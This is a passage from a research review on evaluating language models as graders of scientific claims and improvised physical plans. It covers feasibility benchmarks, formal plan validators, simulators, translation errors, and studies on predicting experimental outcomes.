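| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | 70% | 72% | 71% | 63% |

Compared with worked examples alone, retrieval changed accuracy by at most two points, and code lowered it for every model. Asking the model to reflect on its answer and revise it didn't help much either, and lowered Sonnet's accuracy by six points. The test of code was weak, though, because the researchers saved money by allowing only one attempt and ten minutes per claim, while the full version of their system allows 25 rounds of debugging and six hours. Purpose-built simulators and formal validators might do better than a script that a model writes in one attempt.

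Retrieval had a large effect on the kind of mistake each model made, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. With worked examples alone, o4-mini accepted 71% of the true claims and rejected 70% of the false ones. With retrieval, it accepted 60% of the true claims and rejected 82% of the false ones. Sonnet also became stricter, with its acceptance of true claims falling from 87% to 64% and its rejection of false ones rising from 56% to 77%. GPT-4o-mini became more permissive, with its acceptance of true claims rising from 58% to 82% and its rejection of false ones falling from 75% to 55%. o4-mini and Sonnet, the two stronger models, may have treated a claim's absence from older papers as evidence against it, but Jansen and colleagues did not test this.

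Models judged quantitative claims, which contain numbers, less accurately than qualitative ones. Jansen and colleagues put the gap at 11 to 19 points, although their results include two smaller gaps, of 8 and 10 points. In its best version, Sonnet judged 78% of the qualitative claims correctly and 63% of the quantitative ones. With only the step-by-step prompt, o4-mini got 47% of the quantitative claims right, slightly worse than guessing. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a model needs some way to check the specific value, by running code or otherwise. This matters for plans, because many of their claims depend on a quantity even when the text gives no number. For example, whether there is enough foil to cover the pizza depends on the area of each.

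When given the source paper, Sonnet judged every claim correctly on the part of the test set that the researchers could afford to run, o4-mini got 96% right, and GPT-4o-mini got 71%. The difficulty for a strong model is therefore judging a claim when no document settles it. Graders of practical solutions usually face this situation, for example when judging whether dough can be rolled out with a hotel towel.

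Even a perfect reasoner would probably score below 100% without access to the source paper. Jansen and colleagues point out that some claims can only be settled by experiment, especially surprising ones, which tend to be the most important.

### Later scores

In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) tested several later models on 615 items from Matter-of-Fact with a deliberately minimal prompt. Given the claim alone, GPT-5.1 scored 68%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67% and Grok 4.1 Fast 65%. All three date from 2025. In the earlier study, Sonnet 3.7 scored 70% without worked examples, so these results show no sign of improvement, though the two studies used different prompts and selections of claims.

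Mohammadi and colleagues then added extracts from the source paper that described its experiments, its outcomes or both. Descriptions of the experiments alone often lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 67% to 53% with all of these descriptions and to 48% with half of them, but GPT-5.1's rose slightly, to 70%.

Five models that saw both the experiments and the outcomes all scored between 64% and 66%, far below the near-perfect scores that Jansen and colleagues obtained with the whole paper. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the models don't integrate evidence well. That may be part of the reason, but the extracts are also a likely cause, since five quite different models scored almost the same. A model with the full paper can easily catch a claim with one altered number, but it can't do so from an extract that leaves the number out.

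A second dataset in the same study, REASONS, contains only claims that the scientific literature supports, so a model that accepted every claim would score 100%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 79% when given only the claims and 98% when also given descriptions of the experiments. On the balanced Matter-of-Fact claims, the same descriptions lowered its accuracy from 60% to 55%. These figures suggest that a description of a relevant-looking experiment made GPT-4o accept nearly any claim. A confident, detailed plan could well have the same effect on a grader.

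Published scores on both Matter-of-Fact and SFBench appear to stop at models from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Matter-of-Fact is not well suited to testing this, because none of its test claims is newer than April 2025 and a recent model could have been trained on the source papers. Jansen and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in the three models they tested, though a larger model might memorize more. The three models' accuracy differed by only about one point between claims from before and after the end of their training data.

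### The DARPA programme

Both benchmarks received funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) through its Scientific Feasibility (SciFy) programme. The agency wants to judge quickly whether an announcement, such as one about a rival's new weapon material, is believable. Its call for proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), relies on splitting claims into checkable parts, as Tian and colleagues' proposal did. DARPA adds that a capability may be possible in parts but impractical as a whole, and that systems should consider limits of time and cost.

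Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* (2026) illustrates how this could work with a hypothetical country that announces armour made of a self-repairing material. Part of the claim is that the armour stays solid in both polar cold and equatorial heat. If the literature or a simulation indicates that the material would melt on a hot day in the tropics, the whole claim fails.

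SciFy runs for 32 months and covers materials science, then artificial intelligence, then quantum computing. At the end of each stage, the organisers compare the systems' feasibility scores with experts' scores. DARPA set target weighted kappas of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three stages. The last target is ambitious because it is higher than the agreement among SFBench's experts.

In the first stage, each team had 48 hours to assess a set of materials claims with its system. One claim was that fluorine-containing additives let lithium-ion batteries cycle at up to 10 volts. According to Scientific American, all the teams reached the goal of "moderate" agreement with the experts. Clayton Kerce, a member of one team, recalled that the experts changed 19% of their assessments after seeing the systems' analysis. DARPA was still compiling the official figures at the time. If Kerce is right, some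 apparent errors by the systems were errors by the experts, though experts can also abandon a correct opinion after reading a well-written argument.

### SFBench

Costello and colleagues created SFBench for that first stage. Ten materials scientists wrote 197 claims, mostly from scratch, with fewer than 10% based on a model's draft. The benchmark is small, but its claims are less likely to appear in a model's training data than claims taken from papers. The scientists scored each claim on a five-point scale:

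| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | 95% confident that it is feasible |
| +1 | Somewhat likely to be feasible |
| 0 | No strong argument either way |
| −1 | Somewhat unlikely to be feasible |
| −2 | 95% confident that it is infeasible |

A second scientist from the same subfield then scored each claim independently. The quadratic-weighted kappa between the two scientists' scores was 0.56. When their scores had opposite signs, the claim's author reworded the claim, changed the score if the criticism was fair, and sent the claim back to the second scientist. Kappa rose to 0.74.

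The higher figure suits the finished benchmark, because the rewording removed real ambiguities, such as "high pressure" without a value. It probably overstates how well experts agree on unedited claims in candidate solutions, because the second round revisited only the worst disagreements and let each side move towards the other's position. For those claims, 0.56 is probably the more realistic human ceiling.

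Costello and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, o1 (2024), o3 (2025) and GPT-5 (2025), with one prompt, a few worked examples and no web search. Each newer model agreed more with the experts, but none agreed with them as much as the experts agreed with one another. The models' answers were fairly consistent over three runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 means identical answers) of 0.91 for o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5. Running the same model again and averaging the scores would therefore correct few of its mistakes.

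### Why experts graded the explanations

SFBench also requires an explanation of each score, since a system can give −2 for a bad reason. A program can compare the scores, but Costello and colleagues had experts grade the explanations by hand. A claim may have several good explanations, and the benchmark records only one. Language models can also struggle to compare technical arguments, and a model used as a judge may favour text from models in its own family. Grading explanations is itself open-ended, so using a language model to do it would have required the kind of grader that the benchmark is meant to test.

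The experts rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and again for completeness. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two results. An explanation rated 4 for correctness and 3 for completeness gets 0.75 and 0.5, for a combined score of 0.6.

A system can fully explain why a claim is infeasible by giving one fatal reason, but to explain why a claim is feasible, it must cover every aspect that the expert considers crucial.

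The experts' own explanations don't always meet this standard. One claim with a score of +2 is that an aluminium alloy can keep its grains to 10 microns or less while it stretches by more than 300%. The recorded explanation is that commercial alloys already have grains that small and that the added particles should not enlarge them, but it doesn't mention the stretching. Another materials scientist would probably think the missing point was too obvious to need stating, but a grader that followed the rubric literally would mark the explanation down.

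### Why hard feasible claims are difficult to write

The scientists found it much easier to write difficult infeasible claims than difficult feasible ones. For an infeasible claim, they could take a known alloy, raise the share of one element until the structure changed and the metal became brittle, then describe a use that requires the metal to bend. No paper would discuss that exact alloy, so a system would have to reason about it, but other experts would readily agree that the claim was wrong.

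The same approach doesn't work for feasible claims. A small change to something known to work gives an obviously feasible claim, but a larger change gives one that experts can't agree on without an experiment, so few claims are new, hard for a model to judge and still clearly feasible to a second expert.

This could distort the results of any such benchmark. If the strange claims are mostly infeasible and the familiar ones mostly feasible, a model can score well by treating strangeness as a sign of infeasibility. Costello and colleagues do not report a test for this shortcut. Relying on it would be a serious fault in a grader of MacGyver solutions, because most of the solvable problems require using an object in an unusual way.

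### Newer models on a neighbouring task

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a related question, whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. It collected 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers and labelled them sound or unsound based on the scores that conference reviewers had given the full papers. On average, 12 models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 72% and GPT-5.4 approved 35%. The reviewers had seen results that the models could not, which might make the models look worse than they are. But on 327 proposals that experts had judged from the plan alone, the average approval rate for unsound proposals was still 65%.

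Ho and colleagues also told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. With this stricter prompt, the average approval rate fell to 20% for unsound proposals, but it also fell from 92% to 36% for sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Opus 4.6 did better, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones. For most of the models, the prompt changed how often they rejected proposals much more than it improved their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

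### When few of the claims are true

The value of making a model stricter depends on what share of the claims are true. Half of the claims in Matter-of-Fact's test set are true, but a system that generates thousands of hypotheses may produce very few true ones. Jansen and colleagues consider a case in which 1% are true. They use o4-mini with retrieval as the filter, which had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.82.

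Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 10 are true and 990 are false. The filter passes 6 of the true ones (10 × 0.60) and about 178 of the false ones (990 × 0.18), so only 3% of the roughly 184 that pass are true. The filter also discards 4 true hypotheses, which nobody will now test.

Even so, the filter removes over 80% of the experiments and keeps 60% of the discoveries. Jansen and colleagues mention a cost of about $4 per automated experiment with their code-writing system. At that price, and assuming that one experiment settles each hypothesis, the filter cuts the cost of each true finding by about two thirds. This includes the cost of running the models, which is $27 per 1,000 claims for o4-mini and $44 for Sonnet.

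| Filter | Hypotheses that pass | True ones among them | Cost per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | $400 |
| o4-mini with retrieval | about 184 | 6 | about $130 |
| Sonnet 3.7 with examples | about 444 | 8 or 9 | about $210 |

Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 72% against 71%, but it is the more expensive filter here because it lets through 44% of the false hypotheses. It would still be better for someone more concerned about missing a discovery than about the cost of experiments. Accuracy can't guide this choice, because a filter that rejects everything is 99% accurate when 1% of hypotheses are true.

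A filter would need much higher specificity before its approval was good evidence. For half of the hypotheses it passes to be true, with sensitivity still at 0.60, it could pass only 6 of the 990 false ones, a specificity of about 99.4%.

Candidate solutions to practical problems are usually a more even mix of feasible and infeasible. Human raters judged 61.4% of GPT-4's solutions to the solvable MacGyver problems to be feasible. If a grader had the same sensitivity and specificity on those solutions as o4-mini had on materials claims, about 84% of the solutions it accepted would be feasible, but so would about 44% of those it rejected. A person with time to recheck only some of its verdicts would therefore find more errors by starting with the rejections.

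## Where can a grader get its knowledge of the physical world?

A grader can get physical knowledge from five sources: what its language model learned in training, documents it retrieves, calculations it writes and runs, simulators, and formal plan validators. Calculations, simulators and validators can give exact answers, but only about the encoded version of the problem, which a language model usually writes. In several of the systems below, this translation from plain language goes wrong more often than the calculation that follows.

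| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Common facts, such as that foil withstands a hot iron | Whether a remembered fact is right and applies to these objects |
| Retrieved documents | That somebody has measured or done something similar | Anything nobody has written up, including most improvised plans |
| Calculations | Whether quantities fit together, such as the areas of the foil and the pizza | Whether the formula and the numbers suit the situation |
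| Simulators | What follows from a modelled starting state | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Formal validators | Whether the rules allow each action and the plan ends at the goal | Whether the rules match the world |

### Training, documents and calculations

The simplest grader relies only on what a language model learned in training. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models the action lists from 100 household episodes and asked them to flag unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions. In a single pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 85% to 100% of their flags were correct. A rule-based program found only 22% of the errors. Many of the errors were logical, such as switching off a microwave that was never on, so the result doesn't show whether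 the same models would recognize that a rolled towel is too soft to roll out dough.

Giving the judge tools doesn't reliably help. On Matter-of-Fact's materials claims, retrieval barely changed accuracy and short code experiments lowered it. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search made little difference to its judgments or made them worse. A system in the same study that controlled how the judge used its tools did better on some tasks. This suggests that a grader needs a procedure for turning a claim into the right calculation.

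### Boussema's strategy checker

In the master's thesis *Strategy assessment for solving rich physical problems*, Boussema (2023) built such a procedure for problems that its prompt calls "MacGyver-style". The language model, GPT-3.5, only translates the strategy, and a hand-written library of physical relations does the rest. Boussema had reason to separate the two. When asked how to make an object float, ChatGPT suggested removing material to reduce its weight, and repeated the suggestion after being corrected. Cutting a piece off a solid lump of clay doesn't change its density, so it doesn't help the lump float.

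The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 turns the strategy into a graph. Each node is a property of an object, such as the density of the clay, and each arrow means that one property affects another. For "dissolve salt in the water, then put the clay on it", the salt affects the water's density, which affects whether the clay floats.
2. The system builds its own graphs from the library, working backwards from the goal to every property that could affect it. It makes separate graphs for different conditions, such as with and without something dissolved in the water.
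3. It looks for the library graph that shares the most nodes with GPT-3.5's graph, and prefers the simplest if several tie. It ignores any of GPT-3.5's nodes that have no counterpart.
4. It fills in the numbers, passes them along the arrows and tests every constraint. If the strategy leaves an amount open, the system searches for the smallest amount that satisfies all the constraints.

In one test, the strategy is to float an object with a density of 3.03 kg per litre by dissolving a heavy powder in half a litre of liquid. The liquid weighs 0.477 kg and the powder has a density of 6.25 kg per litre. If the volumes simply add up, which is a simplification, the mass of powder *m* must satisfy:

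(0.477 + *m*) ÷ (0.5 + *m* ÷ 6.25) ≥ 3.03

This requires about 2 kg of powder. The solver has 3.23 kg, but half a litre of the liquid can dissolve only 1.45 kg. The system therefore rejects the strategy and can report the solubility limit as the reason, which a person could check.

Boussema tested the system on 20 scenarios, all about making an object float, and a person judged about 84% of its conclusions correct. That means about three errors, too few to give a precise error rate. The numerical step always worked, and most failures came from the translation. For example, one strategy mixed salt with caesium chloride before dissolving both. GPT-3.5 drew the mixture wrongly, so the system matched the strategy to a graph with only one dissolved substance. If caesium chloride alone were not enough to make the object float, the system would reject a strategy that works.

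The library also limits what the system can detect. In another scenario, the strategy is for a robot to hollow out an object so that it floats. Reshaping the material takes a force of about 92 newtons and the robot can exert only 50, so the system correctly rejects the strategy. But it would not have detected impossibly thin walls, because the library had no rule about thickness. The library also covers only states of balance, such as floating, and not flows or changes over time. Checking a plan to heat a pizza with an iron would therefore require adding new physics to the library, as well as new facts about foil.

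### Formal plan validators

A formal validator checks a plan against written rules instead of equations. The rules are usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes PDDL as dividing a task into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

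VAL, a widely used validator, takes both files and a plan. It goes through the plan in order, checks whether each action's preconditions hold, and compares the final state with the goal (*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, 2025). The plan fails if any action is impossible or the goal is not met.

Suppose a one-armed robot must put a mug in a closed fridge, and both are within reach. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, give suitable rules for such a robot, including that it needs a free hand to open anything. A validator with those rules would treat the following plan like this:

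| Action | Preconditions | State before the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | Hand free, mug nearby | Hand free, mug nearby | Passes, and the hand now holds the mug |
| Open the fridge | Hand free, fridge nearby | Hand holding the mug | Fails |
| Put the mug in the fridge | Mug in hand, fridge nearby and open | Undefined | Not checked |

Judging the third action is pointless. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) explains that an invalid action leaves the next state undefined, so later errors are consequences of the first one. If the robot opens the fridge before picking up the mug, all three actions pass and the mug ends up in the fridge, as the goal requires.

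The goal check covers only the conditions listed in the goal. The reordered plan leaves the fridge open, and the validator would reject it only if the goal in the problem file required the door to end up closed. Similarly, it would reject cutting up a comforter to save packing space only if the goal required the comforter to stay in one piece.

Precondition checks are still worth having. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that inapplicable actions were the most frequent failure in plans from four language models, and recommends using validators to block them. But *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) had to use another method because VAL did not support some of the PDDL features the paper's problems required.

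### PerceptTwin

PerceptTwin combines precondition rules with a simulated scene and an LLM judge. A robot scans its surroundings and maps the objects. The system finds or generates a 3D model of each object, and a language model chooses which of the robot's skills, such as opening or slicing, apply to it. A planner then writes a plan, and the simulator runs it and returns an error message if an action's preconditions are not met.

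The judge, GPT-5, compares the scene before and after the plan. It reads the differences as text, including the distances between objects and whether one object is on or inside another. It labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. In one test, the robot had to put a bell pepper in a cooler. The judge rejected the plan because the final scene listed the pepper as on top of the cooler, not inside it. A judge that read only the plan could easily have missed this.

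Gauthier and colleagues tested three planners on five tasks involving blocks and vegetables, with five runs per task and up to five rounds of feedback.

| Planner | Successful plans before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

These improvements are large, but they don't show how much the simulated scene improved the judge's own verdicts. They measure how well the planners repaired their plans using feedback that combined the simulator's error messages with the judge's comments. The researchers checked all the final verdicts by hand and found them accurate in the block and vegetable tasks. During one block task, however, the judge assumed that the tower had to stand inside a box, which the instructions did not say, and twice rejected a plan for that reason.

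They also asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed, using either a video of the scanned scene or a video of the simulated plan. The simulation video raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points for plans with failed preconditions, where it could show the error message. For plans that ran to the end but might have produced the wrong result, the improvement was not statistically significant.

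PerceptTwin simulates actions such as slicing only by changing a text label, so it lacks the physical detail that a grader of improvised plans needs most. If the robot is near an onion and holds something labelled as a slicing tool, the onion becomes "sliced", however blunt the tool is.

### Judges with and without a simulator

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, made a more direct comparison. They took 32 programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids, and made a copy of each with small defects, such as a flipped sign, that did not stop it from running. Two models first judged from the code alone whether each program was physically valid. The models could then run tests and revise their answers.

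Running tests raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.3 points when it answered without extended reasoning. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, with extended reasoning, was right 93% of the time from reading the code alone, and running tests added only 1.9 points. A simulator may therefore help a strong judge much less than a weak one, at least on standard physics that the judge can work out without it.

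A grader could reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Even with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed all the defects in 31% of the cases where it correctly rejected a program. It had often noticed the strange output but blamed the wrong part of the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one real defect.

A poor simulator can also make a check nearly worthless. Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, used GPT-4o to plan tasks for a robot arm and tested the plans with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. The share of correct plans rose from 93% (56 of 60) to 100%. With a weaker world model it reached 95%, but that model's approval was a poor predictor of success. The robot succeeded with 59% of the plans the model approved and 67% of those it did not approve. Some of those failures were slips by the arm, but the weaker model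 was also worse at ranking plans for 42 real scenes, where slips played no part. It put a correct plan first in 71% of the scenes, compared with 98% for the better model.

Results from laboratory work are also mixed. *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that finds and repairs errors in protocols, classified 66.9% of errors correctly, only two percentage points more than the best language model used directly. Adding a memory of earlier troubleshooting raised its accuracy to 76.8%. In *PRISM* (2026), most models needed feedback from a simulator to produce a physically valid protocol for PCR, a method of copying DNA. The protocols still needed scientific review, because robots can carry out a protocol without colliding even if it leaves out something the experiment needs.

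### Errors in the translation

Translation is the main difficulty with all these checks. A program can detect a missing bracket or an undeclared object, but not a wrong starting fact, because the PDDL is still valid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models usually write valid PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

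Physics simulations have the same problem. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write input files for MOOSE, a widely used simulator, from 220 descriptions. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the files that ran differed from the expert's version of the problem. The rate was 68% for GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, though it was tested with reasoning switched off. Of the 63 faulty files whose results the researchers could compare, 56 gave answers that differed from the expert's by more than 1%.

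The translator can make a bad plan pass by leaving out the requirement that the pizza be completely wrapped, or make a good plan fail by leaving out the foil in the hotel room. It can also hide a mistake in the plan. *LexiCon* (2025) replaces an action that doesn't fit its format with the formal action whose spelling is closest. In a kitchen with no "cut" action, "cut the dough" could become "put the dough", and the validator would then check a different plan from the one proposed.

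Another language model asked to check the translation can also make mistakes. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, required each translation to pass a parser, a planner, VAL and an LLM critic. On problems involving time and quantities, 73% passed every check when the prompt included an example, but only 7% matched the expert's version. Some of the others may have been acceptable alternatives. But when the researchers checked 24 translations by hand, the critic agreed with them on only 13. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

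Models translate more reliably when they have less to translate. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models each translated more than 92% of video-game testers' goals correctly. The models had to translate only goals, and only in a narrow field. A benchmark designer could write each problem's objects, rules and goal by hand, so that the model has to translate only the candidate solution. That would be practical for a few dozen problems, but a great deal of work for MacGyver's 1,683.

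It also helps to test whether the simulator responds to the detail in question. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated simulator of loan applications that reproduced every past record. Each applicant in those records took exactly one day to fill in a form, and the program used one day for everyone. When the test changed an applicant's time to one second, the simulator's result was a day late.

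Their remedy is to change an input of the same kind and see whether the output changes as it should. In one set of programs, 277 answers were wrong, and 207 of them passed a check against past records. Only 5 passed the new tests, which still accepted about 80% of all answers. A grader could do something similar with the pizza plan by shrinking the foil to the size of a stamp. If the plan still passes, the simulator isn't using the size of the foil.

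### Uses that nobody listed

Unusual uses of objects are harder to handle, because many simulators cannot represent them. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a text-based simulator in which every tool has a list of the actions it makes possible. Picking up a cloth, for example, allows an agent to clean. A wine bottle can flatten dough in such a simulator only if somebody has put rolling on the bottle's list. Most of MacGyver's solvable problems depend on an unusual use like this, so a grader that treated unlisted uses as impossible would reject many of the best answers.

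A judge without a simulator can make a similar mistake. Hariharan and colleagues found that their judges sometimes deleted a valid second use of an object, such as picking up a plate again while setting a table.

Boussema's approach is more promising here because it treats an object as a collection of properties. A metal bar can transmit force, conduct heat or carry electricity, depending on what the plan needs. Likewise, a wine bottle would be a hard, smooth cylinder, and a rolled towel a soft one. The grader needs values for those properties, which the problem text rarely gives. A photograph wouldn't fully solve this. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

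When a simulator can't represent an action, the safest verdict is "unresolved". The checker that Song, Liu and colleagues built for MOOSE files returns "satisfied", "violated" or "unresolved", and never accepts a file it can't fully interpret. A grader of everyday plans could send its unresolved claims to a person, who might need only simple items, such as a bottle and some dough, to test them.

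## Can a grader predict what would happen if a solution were carried out?

Language models can often predict outcomes better than chance, but not reliably enough to replace a trial. In one demanding test on new laboratory experiments, the best model answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. In a more recent study of machine-learning experiments, the best model correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. Neither study tested predictions about everyday plans.

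### A possible step with the wrong result

Suppose someone wants to cool a hot kitchen and proposes leaving the fridge door open. The door opens and cold air comes out, so the step is possible. But a fridge only moves heat from its inside to the coils at the back, and its motor adds more heat. Since the coils are in the kitchen too, the room gets warmer.

A grader can judge that the step is possible by knowing only that fridge doors open, but to predict the result, it has to consider everything else the fridge does over the next few hours and work out which effect is larger.

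Basic physics is enough to predict the outcome in the fridge case. Other outcomes depend on amounts, such as whether a slice of pizza heats through before its base burns. Even specialists are uncertain about some outcomes. For example, a biologist can soak the larvae of a marine worm in any of several antifreeze chemicals, freeze them and thaw them. Every step is possible, but it is hard to predict which chemical will keep the most larvae alive. When researchers tried it with a three-minute soak, the individual chemicals all gave the same survival rate.

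### Predicting new laboratory experiments

The larvae question comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the data company Scale AI with 405 such questions from physics, biology (including neuroscience) and chemistry. The questions come only from papers that appeared after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training, and the models had no web search.

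For each question, an expert chose a paper and wrote down the experimental set-up, what the researchers measured, a question about the outcome and the correct answer. The expert also listed background facts that a well-informed scientist would consider. Other experts then checked the question in two rounds. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

A separate group of experts answered questions in their own subfields. The table shows some of the scores Sehwag and colleagues reported for these experts and the 15 models.

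| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 19% | 22% | 21% |
| Human experts | 23% | 9% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 13% | 12% | 15% |

Even the low scores partly reflect guessing. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% overall.

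On the other hand, many of the questions were harder than the one a grader faces. About 28% asked for a number within a set range, and 32% asked for a prediction in the model's own words. A grader of the dough problem only has to predict whether the dough will come out even, not how thick it will be. The models did best on multiple choice, the format closest to a grader's task, and nearly all did worse when the researchers removed the options from the same questions. The newest models tested also date from late 2025.

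The experts' lists of background facts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but lists that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. Removing facts that a model had already learned also lowered its accuracy, so a model can fail to use a fact it has learned. A benchmark designer could therefore add a few relevant facts to each problem, such as how hot an iron gets, even if the grader has probably learned them.

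### Knowing which predictions to trust

An unreliable predictor is still useful if it can tell which of its predictions are likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. ("Feasible" here describes the prediction, not the experiment.)

The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The experts averaged only 20% overall, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the top group, but their predictions for those questions were useful. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever predictability rating they gave, and their confidence in their own answers was no better a guide to accuracy.

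A grader built on these models couldn't use its own confidence to decide which verdicts a person should recheck. But the models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as predictable, so people could mark in advance which problems have predictable outcomes and have the grader score only those.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning experiments make a convenient test because they run on computers and produce a score. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two research ideas to a model and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from the results tables of published papers.

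GPT-4.1 was right on 52% of the pairs of ideas, even when it could consult older papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77%. Wen and colleagues call the untrained models no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, because they asked each model every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so random guessing would have scored only 25%.

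The trained system was right on 29 of 45 pairs, while the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22. A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is better, but the experts' score suggests that the task is hard for them too.

More recent models do fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to working programs, then ran the changed programs. Each program did a task such as identifying dog breeds or detecting toxic comments. Five models predicted the new score from the current program, its score and the proposed change.

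Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its R² was 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. GPT-6 Astra predicted the right direction for 76% and had an R² of 0.38. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so a model could gain some accuracy by recognising what a change was meant to do, although many changes did not have the intended effect.

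Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For each unit of real change, Opus 5.5 predicted about 0.61 units, the slope of the fitted line. But any forecaster who is unsure will predict less than the most extreme results, and a grader's user needs to know how much change to expect after a given prediction. Dividing the published R² of 0.49 by the slope gives an estimate: when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the real improvement averaged about 0.8. By this measure, its predictions were slightly too large.

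Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. An average over many kinds of problem is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader would do on kitchen problems.

### Learning from past results

Records of earlier experiments can improve predictions more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the results of past experiments on a system and asked it to rank new changes to that system. They compared its ranking with the real one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The average correlation over five systems rose from 0.51 without the records to 0.77 with them.

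On one of these systems, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Keeping the effort low but adding records increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models also did slightly better with records than the strongest did without them.

Records from other systems helped less, and they can mislead. In one case, changes to a training method called Muon had mostly improved other systems, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement for a system that already used Muon. The change made that system worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any records. A language model can account for a different starting point, which is a reason to use one instead of just looking up similar cases.

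A grader of physical plans could use records in the same way. If someone had tried to roll dough with twenty household objects and recorded the results, a model could probably predict the result for a twenty-first quite well. But Wang and colleagues drew on over 2,600 recorded experiments, and there is no obvious similar collection of records for improvised household plans.

Feedback during the work also helps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) let models design a series of machine-learning experiments and see each result before choosing the next. Opus 5.5 reached a score comparable to that of the best human experts with less than half the computing time, although this estimate is uncertain. A grader that sees only a finished plan has no results to correct its expectations.

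### Do ratings of a plan match how it turns out?

All of these studies compare predictions with results, but most graders are tested against people's ratings of the written solution. Those ratings are a safe substitute only if they match what would happen if the solution were carried out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether expert ratings of research ideas predict ratings of the finished projects. Experts first rated 43 ideas on paper, 24 generated by a language model and 19 written by human experts. Then 43 researchers carried out one idea each, spending 103 hours on average. Reviewers then rated the finished projects without being told which ideas came from the model.

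| Rating (1 to 10) | Model's ideas, before → after | Correlation | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 |
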